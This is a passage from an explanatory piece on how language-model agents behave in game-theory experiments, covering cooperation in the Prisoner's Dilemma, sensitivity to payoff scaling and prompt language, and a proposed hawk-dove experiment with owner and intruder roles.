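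Affonso also found that models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less in bargaining. This is another reason not to infer how an agent would behave in a contest over a prize from how it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. On an index of risk-taking, 20 of the 25 models scored very low, which would have been hard to predict from Payne's crises.

Two similar games gave opposite results, and a researcher who had seen only one would have predicted the other wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 59% of the time in the tenth and last round of Affonso's games, when its opponent could no longer punish it. In Chupilkin's game, pairs of Claude Sonnet agents never got through ten announced periods without an attack. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model, however, and an attack in Chupilkin's game also prevents any reply.

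AI agents can also respond to changes in payoffs that should make no difference. In the hawk-dove game, for example, multiplying both the prize and the injury cost by a hundred leaves the stable share of Hawks unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Five models played 10,000 games in five languages, with payoffs multiplied by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions for different models.

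When no number in the payoff table was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more after reading that they were selfish than after reading that they were cooperative. At larger payoff scales, Claude and Gemini reversed this pattern. The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt, but not all of that difference comes from the language itself, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then told the models to maximise their reward.

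Models can also identify the better choice but not make it. In the shared-pool game of Huynh and colleagues, several models identified which of two plans earned more at different levels of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk and contributing could only reduce their payoff. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced these contributions for most models, but more neutral wording did not.

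Researchers can measure what models earn against each other and calculate which would spread under selection, as Huynh and colleagues did. But if a different prompt or unit of payment changes those earnings, it may also change which model spreads. Such predictions need testing under many wordings before anyone relies on them.

### The experiment that is missing

There seems to be no published experiment in which AI agents play a hawk-dove contest with visible roles, such as owner and intruder, and spread according to their payoffs. Language models have been tested on Chicken, however. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how willing a model is to escalate or concede as the risk of mutual loss grows. The experiments described here do not show agents developing ownership or turn-taking on their own.

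Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could let a varied population of agents compete for a prize worth 4 points, with injury subtracting 10, and copy agents according to their average payoffs. About 16% of contests should become fights if there are no roles, and almost none should if there are roles that both agents can see.

Some versions of the experiment should replace the labels "owner" and "intruder" with neutral ones, such as two arbitrary colours. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about property, so they might respect owners from the start, without selection. With arbitrary colours, a convention could arise only within the population, and separate populations should sometimes settle on opposite rules.

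Researchers could also use the same population to test commitment. Some agents could lock in a decision to escalate and show it to their opponent before the opponent moved. If opponents yielded, these agents should spread until fights with each other cancelled their advantage. Researchers could then hide the locked-in decision from opponents and check whether the advantage disappeared.
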